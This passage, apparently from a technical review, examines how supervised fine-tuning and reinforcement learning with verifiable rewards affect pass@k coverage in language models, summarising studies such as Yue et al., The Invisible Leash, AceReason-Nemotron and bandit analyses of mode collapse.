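One group of researchers concluded that the final checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning is often past a better operating point, but they based this on losses in other tasks, not on pass@k. They fine-tuned models on mathematics or medicine, then measured general ability by the average score on IFEval (following instructions), Natural Questions (factual knowledge) and BBH (general reasoning), with a single greedy answer to each question. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its mathematics score rose from 35.3% to 50.6%, while its general score fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. Most of that fall came from Natural Questions, where its score dropped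 from 26.4% to 2.1%. A model can forget other skills in this way whether or not there are mathematics problems it can no longer solve at large k.

Their study concentrates on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. One such method, orthogonal fine-tuning, rotates the base model's weight matrices, so Huang and colleagues scaled the strength of the rotation instead of averaging the parameters directly. For Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics, this gave the following scores:

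| α | Mathematics | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| 0.1 | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| 0.3 | 45.8% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| 0.7 | 47.4% | 45.3% |
| 0.9 | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| 1 (final model) | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Going back to α = 0.5 lowers the mathematics score by 0.3 points and recovers nearly all of the loss on general tasks. The mathematics scores are uneven towards the end of the path, where the score at α = 0.9 is well below the scores at the settings on either side, so a difference of a point or two between settings means little. It is clearer that most of the gain in mathematics comes in the first third of the path, and most of the loss on general tasks comes after that.

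Overshooting along this path differs somewhat from training for too long. The parameters don't move in a straight line during training, so the model at α = 0.5 is different from the model halfway through training. Huang and colleagues plotted the saved checkpoints by their scores for mathematics and general ability. The checkpoints traced a different curve from the interpolated models and did not reach the same combinations of scores, so stopping earlier would not have produced the best of the interpolated models.

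They measured pass@64 only after reinforcement learning. Extending a full-parameter GRPO run from 200 to 500 steps raised average pass@1 across three benchmarks from 47.6% to 48.9% but lowered average pass@64 from 78.6% to 73.6%. Three problems on the 2024 AIME and two on AMC23, another small competition set, account for the whole drop, because pass@64 on the 500-problem MATH benchmark hardly changed. In the orthogonal version of the 500-step run, interpolating back to α = 0.7 raised pass@64 from 75.8% to 78.5%. This α was the best of those they tried on the same test problems, which biases the result somewhat upward.

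### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. This choice may be wrong because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If further fine-tuning lowers the success probability on a problem from 0.05 to 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts includes a success falls from 56% to 1.6%, and the model will rarely have a chance to improve on that problem during reinforcement learning.

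Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested which scores of a fine-tuned model predict its performance after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, trained each further by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and measured the final pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. One set of experiments varied the number of fine-tuning examples and epochs, and the other used a single epoch and varied the choice of examples, such as only the shortest or only the longest solutions. They then ranked the models by pass@1 and by pass@64 before reinforcement learning, and calculated the rank correlation of each ordering with the ordering by final pass@1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orderings are identical.

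| What varied | Model | Correlation for pass@1 | Correlation for pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 predicted results after reinforcement learning fairly well, and pass@64 predicted them much better. The models whose pass@1 was misleadingly high had mostly trained on repeated or easy material. When Mistral was trained repeatedly on the same data, for example, its pass@1 improved for up to four epochs of supervised fine-tuning, but its result after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Training only on short solutions raised pass@1 quickly but left less room for later improvement. Some repetition was still useful, since two epochs on half the examples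 usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them for the same amount of computation, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Pass@64 was better at ranking the models than at predicting their exact scores. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the Mistral models from the first set of experiments and used it to predict the results of the other half. Pass@64 explained 57% of the variation on average, with a large standard error of 32 points. The loss on held-out solutions, which also worsens as a model overfits, explained 79%. It ranked the models almost as well as pass@64, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, and takes less compute because it requires no sampling. But it can only compare models whose training data came from the same source, so it could not be used to choose between datasets.

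Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base but left it out of these correlations. Its results after reinforcement learning were much the same whichever fine-tuned version training started from, so no score for the starting checkpoint could do much to predict the outcome.

The checkpoint with the highest pass@k is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning either. Dang and colleagues ran GRPO from three versions of the same model: the last fine-tuned checkpoint, an earlier one with the highest pass@4, and a weight average of an early and a late checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint led to better results than the last one, but the average led to the best. It combined the early checkpoint's coverage with a high pass@1, so GRPO had more successes to learn from. The choice matters because reinforcement learning may not restore diversity that fine-tuning has removed, as they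 prove for a simplified case.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give a more extreme example. They taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run code while reasoning, and used pass@k and response length to decide when to stop supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning was stable from the checkpoint after eight epochs but collapsed from the one after 16, even though the later checkpoint had the higher pass@1. It also collapsed from the checkpoint after one epoch, which had learned to call the code tool often but not to use it well. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse from the 16-epoch checkpoint to a mismatch between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the model. The two assigned different probabilities to the same text, and the gap was about five times as large after 16 epochs as after eight.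 This collapse is a reason not to choose a checkpoint by pass@1 alone, but it is only indirect evidence that lost coverage was the cause.

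## Does reinforcement learning reduce the range of problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often reduces the range of problems a model can solve, though usually by a small amount. In most comparisons that draw hundreds or thousands of samples per problem, the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the starting model could, and these outnumber the problems it newly solves. In the largest set of comparisons, six trained models each lost between 1% and 7% of the problems that their starting models could solve. A few studies report that the trained model has a higher pass@k than the starting model at every k tested, and on some tasks the gain is large and clear.

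### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared reasoning models published by other groups with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions of each that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also included two stronger models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which do well on the 2024 AIME.

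All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The top-p setting restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. The base and trained models received the same prompt, with no worked examples. They generated 128 samples per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC23.

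The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128, or roughly 25 of the 272 problems. On the 2024 AIME, the trained models led by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them at large k.

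The same trend appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test. The two programming models were a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems and DeepCoder-14B, which started from a distilled model. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on geometry problems and found that its coverage was wider before the training.

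They then checked whether the trained model's solutions were new. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 solutions each from Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version and calculated their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model assigns the text's tokens higher probability on average. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more typical solutions. This fits the view that training mainly increases the frequency of solutions the base model was already likely to produce, but two problems are a very small sample.

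Most of these models are small by current standards. In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues described a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model they consider near the frontier in reasoning, and said their conclusion also held for that model. But in a 2026 result, AuXSpec, a fairly large model with 27 billion parameters, had a higher pass@k than its starting model up to k = 256.

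### Most of the loss comes late

To see how the loss develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested the model on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection and on 500 MATH problems.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 |
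|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Over the whole run, pass@1 on the 821 test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of about 43 problems. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

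During those last 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose by another 16.4 points, so the model was mostly improving on problems it had already seen. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover 2,000 problems about 29 times. Even on the training problems, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points.

A comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms in the same paper also suggests that the early stage of training reduces coverage only slightly. The GRPO result is from step 150, but Yue and colleagues do not state how long they trained with the other five algorithms. Every algorithm more than doubled pass@1 on the test problems, and most left pass@256 about the same. Pass@256 ranged from 67.0% with DAPO to 69.7% with Reinforce++, with PPO at 69.2% and the base model at 69.1%. On MATH, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256.

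Yue and colleagues interpret these figures differently. They consider current algorithms far from making full use of what the base model can already do, because all six trained models had a pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 on the test problems.

Two training changes did not prevent the crossover. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but that run lasted only 220 steps, so some of the improvement may have come from stopping earlier. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model lowered pass@128 a lot and left pass@1 about the same.

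Wu and colleagues also found that losses grew faster later in training. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model every 30 steps during their DAPO run. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 85.5% in the first 150 steps and to 79.7% in the next 150. The model had gained 13 of these problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained five and lost 61 after 300. On Minerva, where gains and losses had cancelled out at step 150, pass@256 was four points below its starting value by step 300.

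### Learning from another model's solutions

Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve in Yue and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a much higher pass@k than that base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it did not have, whereas reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model can already produce.

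That comparison involves more than the choice of method, because the distilled model learned from the solutions of a much larger one. Wu and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with DAPO. These are the pass@256 scores:

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
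| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

SFT kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks. DAPO raised it on the two AIME sets, by one and two problems, and lowered it on the other four. On Minerva, the DAPO model led the SFT model with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but trailed it by nearly 12 points with 256 attempts. It gained 12 Minerva problems and lost 34.

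Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce coverage if it runs too long, but in this case reinforcement learning produced narrower coverage than was possible with the same base model and dataset.

### Models that stay ahead

The clearest contrary result comes from Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, May 2025), which describes two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, both started from distilled DeepSeek models. The researchers trained each model on a pool of about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. They raised the limit on response length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and used harder problems in the later stages.

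Chen and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem on version 6 of LiveCodeBench from the 7-billion-parameter model and its starting model. The trained model's pass@k was about ten points higher at every k from 1 to 1,024. If training had only made occasional successes more frequent, this lead would normally have shrunk as k grew. The trained model also solved 30 problems on version 5 and 23 on version 6 that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not report how many problems the starting model solved but the trained model failed.

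Wu and colleagues tested the same model and did not find this gain. With 2,048 samples per problem, it solved 63.4% of the version 6 problems, and its starting model solved 64.1%. On version 5, the figures were 62.5% and 62.8%. Both studies used the same temperature, top-p and limit on response length. Doubling k once more is unlikely to erase a ten-point lead that had held steady from k = 1 to k = 1,024. The difference may come from the selection of problems, the prompts or the software that tested the programs, but neither paper establishes the cause. The AceReason result is therefore good evidence that RLVR can improve programming at small and moderate k, but weaker evidence that it lets a model solve more problems at very large k.

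A month later, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same recipe to a stronger 7-billion-parameter starting model. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model led the starting model by 16.4 points at k = 1, 8.3 at k = 8 and 1.2 at k = 128. The test has 30 problems, so 1.2 points is less than half a problem.

Liu and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to the small range of possible AIME answers, which makes it easier for a weaker model to find the right one in many attempts. Guessing may contribute, but 128 random guesses would include the right answer only about 12% of the time. The lead would also shrink if the starting model were about to overtake the trained one at a larger k, but the test stopped at k = 128. On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, the lead shrank much less, from 8.3 points at k = 1 to about five at k = 128. On each version of the benchmark, the trained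 model also solved more than ten problems that the starting model had failed in 128 attempts.

### Counting gains and losses

Another group at Nvidia proposed in 2025 that reinforcement learning could expand the range of problems a model can solve if training ran long enough. Their method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), keeps long runs stable partly by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically updating that copy. They applied it to a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

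In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's eight authors, counted the problems that ProRL and other models gained or lost the ability to solve after training. They tested the models on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions. For the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter language models, they drew 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and 2,048 for each of the others. They drew half as many for the 14-billion-parameter models. They tested OLMo-2 only on mathematics, with 256 samples per problem. They tested the vision model on two sets of mathematics problems with images.

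| Trained model | Parameters | Problems tested | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |
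| OVR (vision model) | 7 billion | 1,304 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The vision model's net loss was only one problem, which is not meaningful by itself, and chance probably explains much of OLMo-2's gains and losses because it had far fewer samples. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ProRL results, where version 2 lost 175 (6.8%) of the 2,563 problems its starting model had solved and gained only 48. The two 14-billion-parameter models each lost about 1%. Larger models may be less prone to losses, but these models also differ in their starting points and training methods.

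ProRL's losses covered several kinds of problems. Version 1 lost 22 Minerva problems and gained none. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, it lost 35 and gained 10. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it lost 26 and gained 3, so some of the losses may involve recall of facts more than reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions under the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after ProRL. On 2024 AIME problems that the model solved before ProRL but not after, average perplexity rose from 1.24 to 1.39, so correct lines of reasoning had become less likely. Perplexity also rose on problems that neither version solved, from 1.82 to 2.20, so the rise was not specific to the problems the model had stopped solving and may reflect a general narrowing of the kinds of text it produces. On OlympiadBench problems that the model solved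 only after ProRL, perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

### Tasks with large gains

Those counts leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained. Wu and colleagues tested 15 sets of these puzzles separately, concentrating on ones that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the starting model. On nine sets, both models solved every puzzle given enough attempts. ProRL kept its lead on three, and the starting model overtook it on the other three. The table shows two of the nine sets and the other six.

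| Puzzle | Starting model, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Starting model, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Patterns in a row of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| BoxNet planning | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
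| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power function | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

The loss is clearest in leg counting, where the task is to find the total number of legs in a list of animals. ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles with one attempt and 30% with two, then stayed at 30% through 1,024 attempts. The starting model solved 4% with one attempt, matched ProRL at k = 128 and reached 40% at k = 1,024. ProRL had become reliable on some puzzles and had practically no chance of solving the rest. The scores mostly move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests a set of about 50 puzzles, so the final gap is probably about five puzzles.

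Graph colouring requires colouring each point in a network differently from its neighbours. On the 20-vertex version, ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles with one attempt and all of them with eight. The starting model solved practically none with four attempts and 41% with 1,024. For anyone limited to a few attempts, ProRL turned an unusable model into a reliable one. But the starting model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts and was still improving.

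Whether such a result counts as a new ability depends on the number of samples. On the dice puzzles, the starting model solved only 48% at k = 1,024, while ProRL had reached 100% with far fewer samples. Stopping there would have suggested that ProRL solved many puzzles its starting model could not, but the starting model solved them all by k = 8,192. On BoxNet, ProRL was still nearly 15 points ahead at k = 16,384, which is the best evidence in this set that training extended the model's range for practical purposes.

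### Curriculum training

GRPO has no direct way to start solving problems on which every rollout fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a small amount of outside help. They worked with five starting models that had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and repeated three steps for each:

1. They drew up to 256 samples for each training problem to find out how many attempts the model needed.
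2. They chose 20 to 43 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all, obtained solutions from a teacher model and fine-tuned the model on them.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems that was hard for the model but still included enough successes to learn from.

After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@256 rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other. Across all five models, 226 problems that the starting model had failed became solvable, and the totals imply that 38 became unsolvable.

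Each round included some distillation, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues compared the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so their comparison cannot show how much the teacher's solutions contributed.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. An older distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' starting model, solved 55.5% with one attempt. The tests may have cut off long responses or rejected correct answers over formatting. If so, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to finish its answers or format them correctly.

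### Why the results differ

The effect of RLVR on coverage depends heavily on the starting model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the small average change across models from ordinary RLVR hid large gains and losses in individual models. Averaged over the three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 9.2% to 12.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

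But differences in starting model and task can't fully explain why the results disagree. DeepCoder-14B and the 14-billion-parameter AceReason model were trained from the same distilled model, and both were tested on LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues report that the starting model catches up with DeepCoder at large k. Chen and colleagues report that AceReason stays about ten points ahead of the starting model up to k = 64, the largest k they tested at 14 billion parameters.

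Flawed training problems may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that DeepCoder's training set included problems whose unit tests accepted some incorrect programs. When they mixed unfiltered problems from such sources into their own training data, accuracy on new problems suddenly dropped partway through training. They suggest that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or write programs that were too slow, because the weak tests rewarded both.

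The number of training steps is a poor predictor of lost coverage unless one also considers how varied the problems are. The first stage of AceReason's training lasted more than 1,000 steps, over twice as long as the whole run in which Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall. But AceReason had tens of thousands of problems available, compared with 2,000 in Yue and colleagues' run. Repeating a small set many times seems more likely to cause losses than a long run on varied problems, although none of these studies varied run length and problem variety separately. ProRL's losses also show that measures to stabilise a long run don't necessarily preserve coverage.

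Answer format can also change the conclusion. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles and generally wrote its answers in the format the verifier accepted. The starting model often wrote fractions in a different notation, put spaces between the letters of a palindrome or added extra markup to structured answers. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and adapted the verifier to accept such answers. With the original checks, the starting model would have scored lower, and more of ProRL's lead would have looked like a new ability to solve the puzzles.

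Formatting errors in only some answers mostly delay the crossover. If a model rarely solves a problem and formats only one in ten of its correct answers properly, it needs about ten times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. A test that stops at k = 128 could miss a crossover that a more tolerant verifier would have shown at a much smaller k. If the model always uses a format that the verifier rejects, more samples will not help, and training that only corrects the format will appear to have taught the model to solve the problem.

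## Why does reinforcement learning lose rare correct solutions?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make correct answers harder to find even when the verifier never rewards a wrong one, most likely because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When the model seldom solves a problem, training has few successes to reinforce, while frequent updates from easier problems keep changing how the model approaches all of them. If those updates make correct solutions to the harder problem even rarer, the model may not sample one in time for training to reverse the change.

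### Groups without a success

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight rollouts in a group will fail about 92% of the time (0.99^8). Yet in an evaluation at k = 256, the same model would solve the problem at least once about 92% of the time.

| Success probability p | Groups of eight with no success | Pass@256 |
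|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.01, about one group in 13 contains a success, so a run that visits each problem once per epoch would produce a successful group for that problem about every 13 epochs. Larger groups help, but even with 64 rollouts, just over half the groups would contain no success. When a single success appears, its large advantage pushes the model strongly towards the correct solution.

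Groups without a success can't explain the losses by themselves, because their update is zero and leaves p unchanged. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that if training on one question had no effect on others, the model would behave exactly like the base model on every question it had not yet solved. The trained model would then never do worse than the base model.

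### Updates made for other problems

Song and colleagues found that models solved fewer of their training questions over the course of reinforcement learning than the base models did with the same number of samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and counted the questions each run had solved at least once. The runs solved questions faster than the base models at first, then slowed down and fell behind. Forgetting can't explain the shortfall, because a question stayed in the count even if the model later stopped solving it.

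During training, the model also tried fewer different answers than the base model on questions it had not yet solved. Song and colleagues conclude that when a model converges on one answer to the questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe how this can happen. Suppose training makes a small update based on solution A to one problem. The effect on solution B to another problem is approximately

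change in log-probability of B = learning rate × similarity × advantage of A

The similarity between solutions A and B is the dot product of their gradients. It is positive if the parameter changes that make A more likely also make B more likely, and negative if they make B less likely. When it is positive, reinforcing a correct A also makes B more likely, but penalising a wrong A makes B less likely. Penalising a failed attempt at an easy problem could therefore make a correct solution to a hard problem less likely, for instance if both begin with the same step.

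Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability of correct solutions sampled from the base models. Training lowered this probability more and more. Between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when this probability fell more. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can shift probability from the base model's correct solutions to other correct ones without lowering p, the total probability of all correct solutions to a problem.

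*ReSI-Math* (2026) gives a more direct example, from reinforcement learning on one problem at a time. In one case, retraining raised success on the target problem from 11 of 16 rollouts to all 16, but success on a family of problems the model had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 rollouts to 23 of 64. The loss is severe at k = 1, although a model with a 36% success rate would still solve those problems within a few dozen attempts. Ordinary training also mixes many problems in each update, which should make such abrupt changes less likely.

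### Training on problems already solved

Training keeps raising p on problems where pass@256 is already close to its maximum, because doing so improves pass@1. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, call this overtraining with respect to pass@256. They argue that it begins as soon as one of a problem's eight rollouts succeeds. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, a problem with one success in eight would have an expected pass@256 of 99.9%. The figure would be lower for a set of mostly very hard problems.

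They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Over the run, the share of problems with at least seven successes in eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but pass@1 on MATH test problems stayed at about 72%. These are the average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench:

| Training completed | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
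|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Yue and colleagues' checkpoints showed a similarly poor tradeoff late in training. Here, though, pass@256 had already fallen by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, so stopping then would have avoided only about half the loss.

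Yuan and colleagues also tracked individual problems from these two benchmarks and the 2025 AIME. The base model solved 711 of 976 problems within 256 samples. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the other 265. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114 problems. The paper's main results imply a net loss of about 90 on the same benchmarks, possibly because the researchers used a looser rule there for finding the answer in a response.

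Some problems are lost or newly solved by chance. If a problem's p did not change and the model solved it five times in total across the two evaluations, all five successes would fall in the first evaluation only 3% of the time. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training, but of the 70 newly solved after two epochs, only three had at least five successes afterwards. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve new problems and that overtraining hides these gains, but their evidence for the gains is much weaker than their evidence for the losses.

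In an experiment to find out which updates cause the losses, models were trained only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger falls in pass@256. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in this experiment penalised failed rollouts even when every rollout in the group had failed. Training on problems with no successes could therefore only make wrong solutions less likely, while training on those with eight could only make correct ones more likely. The experiment shows that the choice of updates matters a great deal, but not whether the benefit came from working on unsolved problems or from penalising failures instead of reinforcing successes.

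### Favouring one correct solution

Training can make some correct solutions rarer even as it makes success more likely. Dang and colleagues prove this for a bandit, a simple model in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Each option stands for a complete strategy for a single problem. K good options always earn a reward of 1, and one bad option always earns 0. The learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^θ, where θ is the option's score, which training adjusts.

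The theorem covers GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes each rewarded choice more probable. It assumes a sufficiently small step size and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under these conditions, as training continues indefinitely, the probability of one good option approaches 1 and the probabilities of all the others approach 0.

Reinforcement learning loses rare correct solutions because rewarding an option makes it more likely to be chosen and rewarded again. When an option with probability q earns a reward, REINFORCE raises its score by the step size times (1 − q) and lowers every other score by the step size times that option's own probability. For example, a learner might have two equally good options, A and B, with probabilities of 0.45 each, and a bad one with 0.10. If it chooses A first and the step size is 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.473 for A,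 0.428 for B and 0.099 for the bad option. Almost all of the probability A gains comes from B, even though B is just as good.

The learner in this bandit eventually succeeds every time, so pass@k improves at every k. Losing option B does harm only if some other problem needs it. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses that situation by treating reasoning as a path through a tree of possible steps. They assume that common paths solve most instances of a task but that some instances need a path containing an improbable step. In one of their examples, reading the digits from left to right is enough to check whether 3.9 > 3.11, but checking whether 0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0 also requires addition.

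Bu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a drift penalty eventually push the probability of each valid rare path below any chosen level, which also lowers success on instances that need such a path. Their proof uses the exact average update instead of an estimate from a few rollouts, so in their model larger groups of rollouts would not prevent the loss. The loss may take a very long time, because the number of updates in the theorem grows exponentially with the path's length. Bu and colleagues also caution against applying their results directly to large models.

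In Dang and colleagues' bandit, if REINFORCE with a drift penalty converges, the good options keep their original proportions. Two good strategies that start at a ratio of three to one end at the same ratio, so the penalty preserves variety but can't restore what an earlier stage of training removed. Bu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a drift penalty and leaving out easy questions each help preserve rare paths. Real training is less predictable, and a small penalty did not prevent the crossover in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

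Real models show the concentration that the bandit theorem describes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B initially solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22. Replay, which reuses earlier solutions in training, reversed the collapse without reducing accuracy.

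### Committing to the wrong solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses a simple model to explain how such concentration could lower pass@k while raising pass@1. For each problem, the starting model has one family of correct solutions, with total probability p, and one family of wrong solutions, with probability 1 − p. By the end of training, the model has committed entirely to one family. It commits to the correct one if p was above some threshold at the start, and to the wrong one otherwise. The change in pass@k for a single problem is then

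commitment to the correct family: +(1 − p)^k

commitment to the wrong family: −[1 − (1 − p)^k]

If the model commits to the wrong family on a problem with p = 0.01, pass@1 on that problem falls by one point and pass@256 falls by 92. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and there are two problems, with p = 0.3 and p = 0.01. After training, the model always solves the first and never the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

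The paper suggests that GRPO can end in this state because updates for easier problems narrow the model's choices before the rare correct family has been reinforced enough. Groups in which every rollout fails don't directly reinforce the wrong family. The paper doesn't claim that GRPO must end this way. If training could use the exact average reward, with a drift penalty, p would rise on every problem where it started above zero, so the explanation depends on small groups and on problems sharing the same parameters.

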